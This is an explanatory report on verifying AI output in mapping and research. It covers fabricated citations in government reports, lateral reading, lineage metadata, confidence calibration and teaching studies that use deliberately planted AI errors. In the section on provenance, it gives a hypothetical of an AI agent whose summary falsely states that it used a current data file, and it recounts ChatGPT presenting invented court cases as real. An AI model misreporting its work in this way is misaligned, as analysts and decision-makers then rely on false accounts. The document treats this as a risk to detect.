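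Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) had a chance to catch invented sources before publication. It had hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the system behind its compliance rules for people on unemployment benefits. DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* includes a list of 12 formatting problems that an official sent Deloitte three days before the final report, which was dated 4 July 2025. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The list did not mention that some of the cited works did not exist.

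A welfare academic noticed the errors, and a journalist wrote to the department in August. The journalist reported that a legal scholar had confirmed that two works cited under her name did not exist, according to a second release of papers, DEWR's *Documents released under FOI*. Deloitte later acknowledged using generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and said this had probably contributed to the errors. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final payment, about A$97,600. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", although it had earlier insisted that the report's findings still stood. The department published a corrected version dated 26 September, then replaced it with another in February 2026, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

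South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy that cited 67 academic works. After the draft was published in April 2026, News24 found that at least six of these works did not exist, although the journals named were real. The journals' editors confirmed this, according to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*. The minister withdrew the draft. In a statement carried by AllAfrica's *South Africa* (2026), he said the most plausible explanation was that the document included AI-generated citations nobody had properly verified.

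Outsiders found the errors in all of these documents, usually because they had a reason to look or knew the field. According to a study in *Nature* cited by ABP Live, over 2.5 per cent of academic papers from 2025 contained at least one possibly invented citation, up from 0.3 per cent the year before.

### Checking a citation

A course could teach the check as four steps, each of which catches a different error.

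1. Find the work in a catalogue whose owner controls what goes into it, such as a court's own database or a publisher's website. A web search is weaker evidence. An education report for Newfoundland and Labrador cited a film that does not exist, but the same citation appears in a university style guide as a sample entry, as Jacobs, in *Education report promoting AI ethics under fire for fake sources*, explains. Someone searching for the film could easily find the sample and take it as confirmation.
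2. Check that the title, author, date and reference number all belong to the same work. In the Haringey case, this would have led straight to the judgment on business rates.
3. Open the work at the cited page and find the passage. Deloitte's report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that, according to the journalist, has neither.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the sentence that cites it. The journalist also complained that Deloitte had cited a real article, under the wrong title, to justify principles for designing the system, when the article argued against excessive conditions on benefits.

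Checking whether a source supports the text takes the most knowledge of the subject and is the easiest step to leave out. A table in the DEWR papers marks each of Deloitte's footnotes as accurate or in need of review, but it has no column for whether the source supports the text. Where Deloitte had cited a non-existent article on social security, the suggested replacement was a real article by the same author about the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. The table also marks the same wrong report number as needing review in two footnotes and as accurate in a third, so even a line-by-line check can be inconsistent.

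Asking an AI to confirm its own sources does not verify them. In *Mata v Avianca*, an American case from 2023 that the High Court of Justice recounts, a court ordered a lawyer to produce cases that nobody could find. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them and submitted the excerpts it wrote. The High Court called checking against an authoritative source "the critical safeguard". It did not think that telling AI tools not to answer when they are unsure, as a British tax tribunal had suggested, would materially reduce the risk.

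Lawyers in England had already received several published warnings about invented cases, and the High Court concluded that guidance alone was insufficient. General warnings have also had weak results in experiments. A supervisor could instead ask for a copy of every cited judgment with the relevant passage marked, because nobody can get a copy from a court's database if the case does not exist.

A reviewer who lacks time to check everything can learn a lot from a sample. A random sample of 20 of the 67 references in the South African draft would have had about an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of the six invented ones. Finding one would have been reason enough to check the rest. Sampling was much less useful for the park table, where mistakes were rarer and unrelated to one another.

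### Lateral reading

Some sources are real but not worth believing. To judge an unfamiliar website, professional fact-checkers quickly leave it and look up what others say about it, a habit called *lateral reading*. The International Life Sciences Institute's website describes it as a non-profit organisation devoted to science that improves health. Andrews (2022) notes in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that a few seconds of searching reveals that giant food companies back it. Andrews also describes earlier research in which suspect websites fooled professional historians far more easily than fact-checkers, who read laterally.

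Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, tested whether schools could teach students to check online sources. Teachers in an American city gave 271 high-school students six lessons of about an hour over three months, while 228 others took the usual course. By the end of the semester, the students who took the lessons had doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites, according to Andrews, but still earned only half the possible points. Whole classes took one course or the other, so differences between classes and teachers make the result less certain than a sample of 499 might suggest.

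An online college course with four one-hour modules changed behaviour more. In *Lateral reading* (2021), the number of students who read laterally, leaving a page to see what others say about it, rose from 3 to 67 out of 87. These students used the method but could still have reached the wrong verdict. Even so, what people do matters more than what they say they would do. When Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2023) tested Canadian school students before a similar course, the students said they preferred some lateral-reading strategies but rarely used them.

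The benefits of very short teaching may fade quickly. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* reports a randomised trial with 2,666 German adults. One group learned to read laterally about news outlets, and another learned to search for evidence on specific claims. Both groups became slightly better at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy material, though some of the gains could be due to chance. Two weeks later, neither group differed detectably from the control group. All three groups had improved by then, perhaps through practice with the test.

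Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 controlled experiments on teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had been taught ahead of about 66 per cent of those who had not. Lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. But results varied widely, and the expected range for a new study is −0.33 to 1.17. If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one such course in seven would have no benefit or make people worse at assessing sources.

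Effects were larger among participants who had already graduated and in courses that used the open internet. This is encouraging for professional training, although the courses may also have differed in other ways that explain the larger effects.

The school, college and German studies tested judgements of websites, news outlets and claims, not answers written by AI. Lateral reading may need adapting for those answers, because a chatbot's reputation is the same for its right answers and its wrong ones, whereas looking up a website's publisher helps a reader judge whether to believe its pages. The reader therefore has to find the sources behind an AI answer and read laterally about those. Even then, lateral reading doesn't replace the fourth step in checking a citation, since Deloitte could have cited a highly respected author for a claim that the author rejects.

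### Tracing a map layer to its origin

A well-kept map layer comes with *metadata*, a description of the data. ISO 19115, the international standard for geographic metadata, includes a section on *lineage*, the history of a layer. A lineage record can include a general statement in plain text, a list of sources and a list of processing steps. Each source has fields for its title, date, scale or resolution, and CRS. Each step has fields for what someone did, why, when and who was responsible. An extension of the standard adds fields for the software, algorithm and settings.

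In a constructed example, the regional analyst opens the record for her park layer, which has a file date of March 2026.

| Entry in the lineage record | What the analyst can work out |
|---|---|
| **Source:** open-space survey, 2015 | Parks that opened after 2015 are missing |
| **Source scale:** 1:250,000 | An error of half a millimetre on the original map is 125 metres on the ground |
| **Source CRS:** ED50, an older European system | The coordinates need converting before she combines them with modern layers |
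| **Step, 2019:** set CRS to ETRS89, the modern system | If someone changed the label without converting the coordinates, every park is more than 100 metres out of place |
| **Step, 2024:** removed sites under 2 hectares | A square park 140 metres on a side is missing |
| **Step, 2026:** exported to a new file format | The file date says nothing about the age of the data |

The checks in the inspection routine would not detect most of these problems. A buffer around a misplaced park still measures 400 metres, and the district areas still add up to the right total. An analyst who looked only at a district she knew might notice a missing park there, but she would not know that every small park in the region was missing for the same reason.

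She can use the record to decide what to check next. She can compare a few parks with a recent aerial photograph to see whether they are in the right place, ask the publisher for a newer survey, or look for a park with a known opening date. If she can't replace the layer, she can still decide whether it suits the question. A possible error of 125 metres matters a great deal for a 400-metre buffer but very little for a map of the region's ten largest parks.

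Many layers have no such record, and ISO 19115 leaves much of the detail optional. A lineage entry may be a single sentence, such as "compiled from various municipal sources". An AI agent can make this worse by combining several layers and returning a new file with no history. The analyst can avoid some of this by asking at the start for the original files, their publishers and dates, the CRS of each one, and the number of records before and after every step. The record counts would show her where Saint Mary's dropped out of the earlier population map.

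### What a good record can't show

An up-to-date park file from the right publisher can still produce undersized buffers if the agent measures in Web Mercator. A course that taught only provenance checking, or only inspection, would therefore leave students unprepared for some predictable errors.

Complete metadata can also describe data that don't suit the question. Suppose the agent uses a land-cover map made from recent satellite images, with every source and processing step correctly recorded. The map shows grass and trees accurately but doesn't distinguish a public park from a members-only golf course. The analyst has to notice that the council asked about public access, which the map doesn't show.

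An AI agent's record of its own work may be wrong. An agent could fail to download the city's current park file, use an older copy and then write in its summary that it used the current one. ChatGPT's excerpts in *Mata v Avianca* were similarly false, because they presented invented cases as real. A log that the software produces automatically as each command runs is better evidence than a summary the model writes afterwards. The best check is to download the file from its publisher and compare it with the one the agent used, because two files with the same name may differ by hundreds of parks.

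Provenance labels on photographs and video have similar limits. Content Credentials, for example, attach a signed record of how a file was made and edited. The signature can reveal whether anyone has changed the record since signing, but a genuine, unedited photograph can still carry a misleading caption. Many genuine photographs have no label because the camera didn't support one or a website removed it. Someone who treats a missing label as a sign of forgery will reject these too.

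Analysts who learn to value metadata could make the same mistake with maps. A small town may survey its parks carefully and publish the results without documentation, while a polished, fully documented national dataset may leave out half of those parks. Missing documentation is a reason to look further, but rejecting a map for that alone would raise the false-alarm rate.

None of these teaching studies measured whether people who learn to trace sources catch more errors in maps. Fendt and colleagues' review covers judging the credibility of texts, and judging a map layer takes different knowledge, such as how a small park appears at a scale of 1:250,000. A trial could teach lineage checking to a randomly chosen half of a group of analysts, then test everyone on maps made from both sound and unsuitable layers. Some of the sound layers should have poor records and some of the unsuitable ones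 should have complete records, so that an analyst couldn't get a perfect score by rejecting every map with missing metadata.

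## Communicating uncertainty to the people who check

The regional analyst can learn from the lineage record that her parks may be 125 metres out of place, but only if she opens it and can work out what a scale of 1:250,000 implies. An AI system could put a warning next to the result instead. The warning is useful only if the system shows it, the analyst understands it, and she passes it on to whoever makes the decision.

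Each of these steps can fail separately. A system may show 95 per cent confidence in a wrong map. An analyst may take "70 per cent confident" to mean that 70 per cent of the map is right. Or she may understand the figure but still write "the map shows" in her council paper, without mentioning the uncertainty.

### What a confidence figure should mean

A system's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the system is right. For example, 90 per cent of the outputs it rates at 90 per cent should be correct. But calibrated ratings can still be useless. In a hypothetical example, three systems produce the same 100 maps, 20 of which are wrong, and differ only in the confidence they show.

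| System | Confidence shown | Maps | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| B | 96% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| | 64% | 50 | 32 | 18 |
| C | 99% | 50 | 48 | 2 |
| | 90% | 50 | 32 | 18 |

Suppose an analyst has time to check 50 maps and recognises every error in the maps she checks. System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show her which maps are more likely to be wrong, so she finds ten errors on average. System B is also calibrated, and she finds 18 on average by checking the maps it rates as 64 per cent likely to be correct.

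System C is overconfident. Its figures are 3 points too high for half of the maps and 26 points too high for the other half, an average of 14.5 points (the *expected calibration error*). But it sorts the maps as well as B does, so she again finds 18 errors if she checks the lower-rated half. If she instead checks only maps rated below 85 per cent, she checks none, because C rates every map at 85 per cent or higher.

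Ratings therefore need discrimination as well as calibration. The area under the ROC curve measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right map has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.5 for system A and 0.75 for systems B and C.

### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had participants read an LLM's answer to an exam or trivia question, with its explanation, and estimate the chance that it was right. They also calculated the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as system B, but the participants' estimates did so less well.

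The area under the curve was about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on exam questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia, but only 0.59 to 0.60 for participants. A reviewer whose judgments had an area of 0.59 would put about 13 of the 20 errors in the doubtful half of the 100 maps, only three more than a random split would.

These models are now old, and most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the exam subjects, so the gap may be smaller for professionals using current systems. But longer explanations made participants more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and that weakness in how people read explanations could well persist.

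In a second set of experiments, the LLM first stated whether it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". To simulate a system whose words match its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements where the stated confidence happened to match the internal confidence. Participants' estimates were then better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve. Across the exam experiments, participants who overruled the LLM were right 33 per cent of the time, while the LLM's answers to those questions were right 39 per cent of the time. These participants had a reason to doubt the LLM but no better answer of their own, whereas an analyst who can measure a buffer has a way to check the output.

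Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of uncertainty with 404 people in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that these expressions affected both trust and reliance, and that people were highly sensitive to the phrasing.

Warren and colleagues ran their own, larger experiment, in which 5,151 American adults each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave five times the usual starting dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most versions also showed high or low confidence, as a label, a percentage or a sentence. The researchers assigned both confidence levels to right and wrong answers, so participants could not use the stated confidence to tell which answers were right.

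On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.77 and incorrect ones at 3.62, so the uninformative label influenced them about as much as whether the answer was correct. Participants only rated a screenshot and did not have to use the answer, so they may have read it less carefully than someone about to take the drug.

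Interviews with eight chatbot users suggested that people also disagree about what confidence means. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One woman assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. An office could prevent some of this confusion by printing the meaning next to the figure, such as "about 85 of every 100 results with this rating are correct".

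Participants in the same study lost more trust when a wrong answer came with high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that systems should err towards showing low confidence. That might protect a system's reputation, but it would also lead analysts to check more maps that are correct.

Some models give confidence ratings that are too high. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones but still systematically overconfident on open-ended questions. Smaller models often gave wrong answers with 80 to 100 per cent confidence. Developers can correct this by comparing past ratings with actual results, as long as the new tasks resemble the old ones.

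### How people use a calibrated figure

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, made this correction before showing people any figures. They sorted GPT-4o's ratings of thousands of statements into 200 groups, then replaced each rating with the share of statements in its group that were true. In the first stage, 1,501 lay people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw the corrected probability that each statement was true, could search the web and earned 35 cents for every correct verdict.

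Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certain to be true than when the AI put the chance at 50 per cent. This is a sensible way to divide their time if the AI's probabilities are calibrated. Participants were right on 62 per cent of the statements that the AI rated at 50 per cent, so their own research helped.

However, participants overruled the AI too often when it was confident. When it put the chance that a statement was true below 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, they checked less, but they would have been right more often by following it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this excessive overruling almost entirely to people's overconfidence in their own information. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true.

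Participants had received an explanation of calibration, answered questions to test their understanding and practised on five statements. They also saw the correct answer after every judgement. This instruction was evidently not enough to make them use the figures well. It may still have helped, but the experiment had no untaught group for comparison.

A second stage compared five arrangements. In some, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and left the others to people. The table shows the share of all statements judged correctly.

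| What people saw | People decided everything | AI decided the confident cases |
|---|---|---|
| No AI rating | 68.9% | 74.7% |
| The AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 74.9% |
| One of three probabilities | 72.5% | – |

Seeing the AI's probability helped people who had to judge every statement. It made almost no difference when the AI decided the easy statements and left people the rest, because a probability close to 50 per cent is little guide to whether a statement is true. This suggests that analysts will find a confidence rating most useful for choosing which maps to check, and much less useful during the check itself.

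Leaving confident outputs unchecked would be risky, because the AI's ratings were calibrated on statements from the same database that the participants judged. A mapping agent used in a new city might give its maps equally high ratings while making more mistakes. An office should therefore check a random sample of the highly rated maps, both to find errors and to learn whether the ratings are still reliable.

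The version with three probabilities (24, 57 and 81 per cent) did as well as the exact figures. Agarwal and colleagues compare it to a traffic light, although participants saw the numbers rather than colours.

### A traffic light for physicians

The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could consult. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured light.

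According to the trial's registered plan, the light worked as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
2. The researchers averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100 per cent, and green only at 100 per cent.

If the benchmark accuracy were 80 per cent, confidence ratings of 90, 75 and 60 would average 75 and produce a red light. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 would average 90 and produce an orange light. A green light would require a rating of 100 from all three models. One of the three was GPT-5.1, so the rating was not fully independent of the system that had supplied the recommendations.

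The physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be small or substantial. If it came entirely from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those. But an average over all six cases doesn't show whether the signals also led physicians to reject some good advice.

The trial tested a display rather than teaching, because both groups had AI training and only one saw the signals. The plan required at least ten hours of training, with hands-on practice. To find out whether physicians learned anything from the signals, researchers would have to remove them and test both groups on new cases. Physicians who had come to depend on the signals might then do worse than those who had never seen them.

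The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the light. The figure might have made physicians more careful with every case, or the light might have directed them to the flawed ones. Adding one group with only the figure and another with only the light would show which helped. A registered trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco uses this kind of design for two other features of medical AI. It separately varies whether a prediction comes with a confidence interval and how the system presents the probability, and half of each participant's cases have misleading predictions.

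A light can also do harm when it is wrong. In a hypothetical example, a physician reviews 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. Without lights, she catches ten of the errors. With lights, she catches 80 per cent of the errors marked red but only 30 per cent of the other errors, because the absence of a red light reassures her.

| Wrong recommendations marked red | Caught among those marked red | Caught among the others | Total caught |
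|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 12 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 8 of 20 | 6.4 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 6 of 20 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 9 |

Under these assumptions, the lights help only if they mark more than eight of the 20 errors. The trial may have favoured the lights, because the researchers had planted the errors. Another LLM might easily spot a planted error but share one that ChatGPT makes by itself. The researchers planned to average three models so that one badly calibrated model would matter less, but averaging can't remove a mistake that all three make.

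### Showing uncertainty on a map

With only a single rating for a whole map, the analyst would not know which part to check. In the earlier example of summer night temperatures, predictions near the sensors are probably better than those for the wooded hills. Mapmakers can show such differences in several ways, and each can mislead differently.

| Display | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
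| A second map next to the first | The size of the likely error everywhere | Readers may not compare the two, or someone may leave the second out of a report |
| Transparency | Uncertain areas look faded | A faded colour can look like a low temperature |
| Hatching | Lines cover areas with a large likely error, and the colours stay visible | Areas without lines look certain |
| Masking | Areas beyond a set limit have no prediction | The blank area may look like missing data, and the rest may look safe |

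Masking suits places outside the area of applicability, where the training data included nothing similar and the model's error estimate may be wrong. Hatching or transparency suits places where the estimated error is large but the estimate is reliable. Using the same pattern for both would hide which places have no relevant data, a lack that more careful reading can't make up for.

A large likely error doesn't always matter for the decision. Suppose the council will plant trees wherever the temperature on a typical summer night exceeds 22 degrees. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the temperature exceeds 22 degrees depends on both the prediction and its typical error (the standard deviation).

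| Place | Predicted temperature | Typical error | Chance of exceeding 22 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old town | 22.3 °C | 1 °C | 62% |
| Industrial estate | 26 °C | 3 °C | 91% |
| Riverside | 20 °C | 1 °C | 2% |

If the analyst has one spare sensor, she should put it in the old town, where the decision has a 38 per cent chance of being wrong, compared with only 9 per cent for the decision to plant on the industrial estate. A map that hatches the largest errors would lead her to the industrial estate instead. For this decision, a map of the chance of exceeding 22 degrees would be more useful.

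The result with three probabilities suggests that such a map might need only a few classes, for example "probably above", "too close to call" and "probably below". That is a guess, because judging statements one at a time is very different from comparing places on a map. To test it, researchers could give groups of analysts maps with different displays and teach a random half of each group how to read theirs. They could then record which places the analysts choose to check, because a quiz on the legend would test only whether the analysts understood the display.

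### Passing uncertainty on to a decision-maker

The councillor who reads the analyst's paper will probably see neither the lights nor the hatching, so the analyst has to explain what they mean for the decision. "The results are subject to uncertainty" is true of every map and doesn't help the council decide. In the earlier park example, she could report how many districts miss the target at 400 metres and how many at 500, so that the councillors see how much the result depends on their choice of distance.

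Even trained readers can misinterpret percentages. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example from breast-cancer screening. In the example, 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, and the test detects 80 per cent of cancers and gives the correct result for 90 per cent of healthy women. Given these figures, many people, including physicians, greatly overestimate the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer.

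Counting people makes the answer easier to see. Of 1,000 women, ten have cancer and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 99 also test positive, so only eight of the 107 women who test positive, or about 7 per cent, have cancer. An analyst could likewise write that "of every 100 districts we flagged, about 13 turn out to be wrong", which is harder to misread than "our check is 70 per cent sensitive".

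### When a warning improves checking

A warning can improve checking only if it distinguishes some outputs from others. For example, an analyst who reads that 40 coastal districts in the park table include areas of sea knows which rows to open and what to compare.

Even a specific signal, such as highlighting the uncertain parts of an AI's output, can make people reject more correct answers. This happened in an earlier study cited by Warren and colleagues, although the highlighting also reduced over-reliance. Evidence that readers can examine may work better. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

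Before adopting a confidence display, an office could try it on past maps whose errors it already knows. It should first see whether the low ratings fall on the maps with errors, then compare analysts' d' with and without the ratings. If the ratings do identify those maps but analysts still miss the errors, the analysts probably need training in the checks rather than a clearer legend.

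## What has been tried in geography and mapping courses

Some geography and mapping teachers show their students faulty AI output, but they have rarely measured whether the students get better at finding the faults. Most published accounts describe what a teacher noticed or what students said afterwards.

### Students who accepted impossible maps

In University Affairs' *Help! AI stole my students’ brains!*, Trembinski describes a first-year course on premodern global history in which all 45 students said they had used AI for at least one assignment in the past year. For one of her own assignments, she had students keep adjusting a prompt until Microsoft's Copilot produced an accurate map, and warned them that AI could generate maps full of errors. Students still accepted maps that labelled Africa as Australia, put India in Europe or marked oceans as continents. Trembinski estimates that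 only about 25 per cent of those who attempted the assignment realised the maps were wrong.

She believes the other 75 per cent knew basic geography but did not glance at the maps. But nobody recorded what the students looked at, and she doesn't report how many attempted the assignment. Copilot may also have been unable to draw an accurate map, in which case some students may have given up and submitted what they had.

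On the final exam, Trembinski asked the class to find six errors in Copilot's map of trade routes across Africa, Europe and Asia around 500 BCE. The map contained far more than six, and nearly everyone answered well. She concludes that students could recognise bad geography but had to be prompted to notice it.

That is plausible, but the exam also differed from the assignment in other ways. It used a different map, counted towards the grade and came after students had worked with several faulty AI outputs. It also included no correct map that a student could wrongly reject. A better-controlled test would give all students the same mixture of right and wrong maps, then ask a random half to look for errors and the other half to choose maps for an essay. The class would mainly need a habit of checking if only the students looking for errors found them, and more geography teaching if both groups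 missed them.

Written instructions to check AI output also failed in a third-year geography course at the University of Wollongong in Australia. Klocker, Carr and Hammersley (2026) describe the course in *Between Pedagogy and Privacy*. Each year, about 100 students interview young adults and analyse the transcripts. Students in 2025 had written instructions to verify anything an AI tool produced and not to give it any interview data. While marking a report, Klocker noticed quotations that did not sound like young adults. She searched all the transcripts, and the quotations were not there. Checks on every other report found more invented quotations, including some that blended phrases from several interviews.

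The teachers don't say how many students were involved, or whether they believed the quotations were real. For 2026 the teachers planned to have students analyse printed transcripts by hand in two three-hour workshops. This protects the people interviewed and gives students practice in analysis, but it won't teach them to check an AI's analysis.

### Courses that bring AI into GIS teaching

In August 2024, nine undergraduates in an introductory GIS course used Map Doctor, a customised version of ChatGPT that comments on map designs. The course had a one-hour lecture and a two-hour laboratory session each week, and teachers assessed laboratory work, presentations and a final project. Students used ordinary ChatGPT for help with the software and Map Doctor for advice on design. Their teachers saw them move from basic technical questions to more sophisticated ones about design. The AI reviewed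 the students' maps, so the results provide little evidence about whether students can review an AI's map.

Benitez teaches Python programming to students of spatial data science at the University of St Andrews. In an interview in *Learning Python Beyond the Prompt* (Leahy, 2026), he describes a session on how LLMs work, in which he demonstrates how a model processes students' prompts and code. The resulting workflows are often far more complex than the exercise requires. He also rewrote the laboratory exercises to use local datasets and file formats that are probably scarce in the models' training data. Students can choose whether to use AI.

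Several students told Benitez, in person or in the course questionnaire, that the session was useful. He also gets fewer questions than before, although the students who do contact him are usually quite lost. Students may be solving the easy problems with AI, or getting stuck later and more badly. When Leahy asked how he had evaluated the approach, Benitez was not sure how to answer, because the course's learning outcomes are not tied to AI. An overcomplicated program is easier to question than a neat one that uses the wrong unit, so his students may get little practice with plausible errors.

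Hochmair (2025), in *Use and Effectiveness of Chatbots as Support Tools in GIS Programming Course*, studied 24 students in a graduate course at the University of Florida. For an early exercise with no spatial content, half the class received two introductory videos on generative AI and explicit permission to use a chatbot. The other half received the videos with the next exercise. Everyone then took an eight-question programming quiz, with the code shown as an image so that nobody could paste it into a chatbot.

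Students whom the course had introduced to chatbots tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.45 among 20 students that was only just statistically significant. Hochmair points out that the quiz did not count towards the grade, so these students may have tried less hard. The study also did not compare chatbot users with non-users. About 74 per cent of the class used a chatbot for the exercise, so some students without the videos must have used one too.

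In a later assignment, all the students had a chatbot write a program to draw city blocks as polygons and print their areas. They then corrected the program and rated its quality. Most often they only had to replace a made-up file path with the real one. Students who changed less rated the code higher. But a student who didn't notice that the areas were in the wrong unit would also have changed less, so a high rating doesn't show that the code was right.

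The study closest to a controlled experiment with seeded geographical errors took place in a Spanish primary school. Bueno-Picazo and Tirado-Olivares (2026), in *Generative AI in Geography Education*, taught 45 pupils aged 10 and 11 about a type of storm that had recently flooded the Valencia area. In three 45-minute lessons, the pupils read AI-written news articles with AI-generated pictures that contained deliberate errors. One class looked things up with ChatGPT and the other with Google. At the end of each lesson, the pupils were asked whether anything in the picture seemed strange or out of place, and the class then discussed the errors so that nobody would take them for facts.

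The researchers tested pupils' knowledge of the storm and reasoning about it, but did not score how many errors they found in the pictures. Both classes saw the faulty pictures, so the study can't show what effect the errors had. The study was designed to compare ChatGPT with Google, and that result is also weaker than the headline claim that ChatGPT outperformed Google. Pupils with ChatGPT improved from 5.0 to 5.8 and those with Google from 5.7 to 6.0, and the final scores did not differ significantly.

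One general web search and one search of the research archive arXiv found no controlled experiment that planted errors in maps or GIS results and measured whether people caught them. PubMed and education journal databases were not searched, so such an experiment may exist.

### Surveys of teachers, students and employers

WGIC, AGILE, UNIGIS, the mapping-software company Esri and a specialty group of the American Association of Geographers (AAG) have sent GIS teachers a questionnaire about AI, the *Community Survey*. Its 24 questions cover topics such as course content, student demand, concerns and barriers. One is about "vibe coding", in which students have an AI write programs from plain-language requests, but none covers whether students catch wrong results. The organisations planned to share their findings from June 2026, but a web search did not find them.

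Student surveys also tend to collect opinions. *Perspectives from Students using ChatGPT*, for example, covers an online GIS course at Simon Fraser University in Canada that attracts 250 to 300 students. A teacher could also use a course of that size for a useful test of how well students catch errors, because more than 100 students could be randomly assigned to each version of a lesson.

Corbley's *Global Research Reveals Geospatial Workforce Skills Gap in AI Technologies* reports on interviews and online surveys with almost 1,000 people across the mapping industry, conducted by the consultancy Global Marketing Insights. Employers increasingly expect new staff to know data science and machine learning as well as the fundamentals of mapping. The consultancy's chief executive says the workforce's skills are 10 to 15 years behind what employers need. A trade association and a recruitment firm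 funded the study, and both could benefit from concern about a skills shortage. The article gives no percentages and doesn't discuss whether staff can tell when an AI's map is wrong.

It also gives little detail about training for people already in work. The chief executive says employers must not neglect this training, and she praises education sessions at a remote-sensing conference as a first step. No separate search covered professional training, so this report may omit existing courses on checking AI output. The university results may not apply to such courses, because an experienced analyst may already know the checks but have less time and more confidence than a student.

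### Whether to start with fundamentals or with errors

Many GIS teachers want students to learn the subject before they use AI. Benitez wants them to learn the basics and then use AI to work faster. Hochmair recommends introducing AI gradually after students have learned the foundations, because they need some knowledge to verify what a chatbot tells them. In *GEOAI for Education*, a white paper from Old Dominion University, Whytlaw wants students to know geospatial concepts, programming and data science before they take a course on AI for spatial analysis.

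Whytlaw reviewed published literature but did not test students, and she leaves open how a teacher should measure mastery. She suggests that a class first map land cover with an established index, such as one that detects vegetation from satellite images, and then add machine learning. Students would then have their own result to compare with the model's. She also prefers traditional methods for buffers and joins, which follow fixed rules.

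Esri Canada's *Teaching and Learning GIS in the Age of AI* makes a similar case, grouping the skills students need under framing a problem, spatial thinking, command of the workflow, and ethics. One lesson maps household income in Halifax by small census areas, which show pockets of high and low income, and then maps the same data by larger postal areas, where most of those pockets disappear. Students also learn to ask where a dataset came from and what it leaves out. Elsewhere in the series, Esri Canada says that general AI training almost never covers such properties of spatial data. The material includes no test of whether the teaching works.

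There is little direct evidence for starting with fundamentals. Hochmair's quiz suggests that introducing chatbots early may hinder learning to read code, but it did not test whether students could catch errors. The breast-imaging experiment, though outside mapping, provides better support because misleading AI estimates swayed early-stage residents but hardly affected advanced ones.

Trembinski sees value in classrooms without technology, but thinks students first have to understand the limits of AI, because they trust it too much and don't believe they are smarter than it. Starting with those limits may also motivate students, since someone who has just approved a map with 246-metre buffers labelled "400 metres" has a reason to find out what a projection does. UMBC, a university in Maryland, also uses generative AI in its GIS programme for coding, spatial analysis and research design. The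 programme says its students "know when and when not to trust it", but this is its own description.

The most detailed study of teaching with planted AI errors comes from programming. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, worked with 917 students in a first-year course at the University of Auckland. AI models now solve many beginners' exercises correctly, so students have little reason to read the code closely. The researchers therefore had their system add errors:

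1. The student describes the required program in words, and an AI model writes it.
2. The system runs the program against hidden tests. If it fails, the student sees the code unchanged, along with the failed tests.
3. If it passes, the system sends it back to the same model with instructions to plant a realistic error. The model writes five faulty versions.
4. The student receives the first version that compiles but fails a test. If there isn't one, the student receives the correct program.

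One planted error made a program count every negative number twice, and another made a search start one position outside the list. The system did not label the planted errors. The table shows how students responded when the first program in an exercise was faulty.

| | AI's own error | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Student wrote a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
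| Next attempt solved the problem | 51% | 90% |
| Median size of the student's edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

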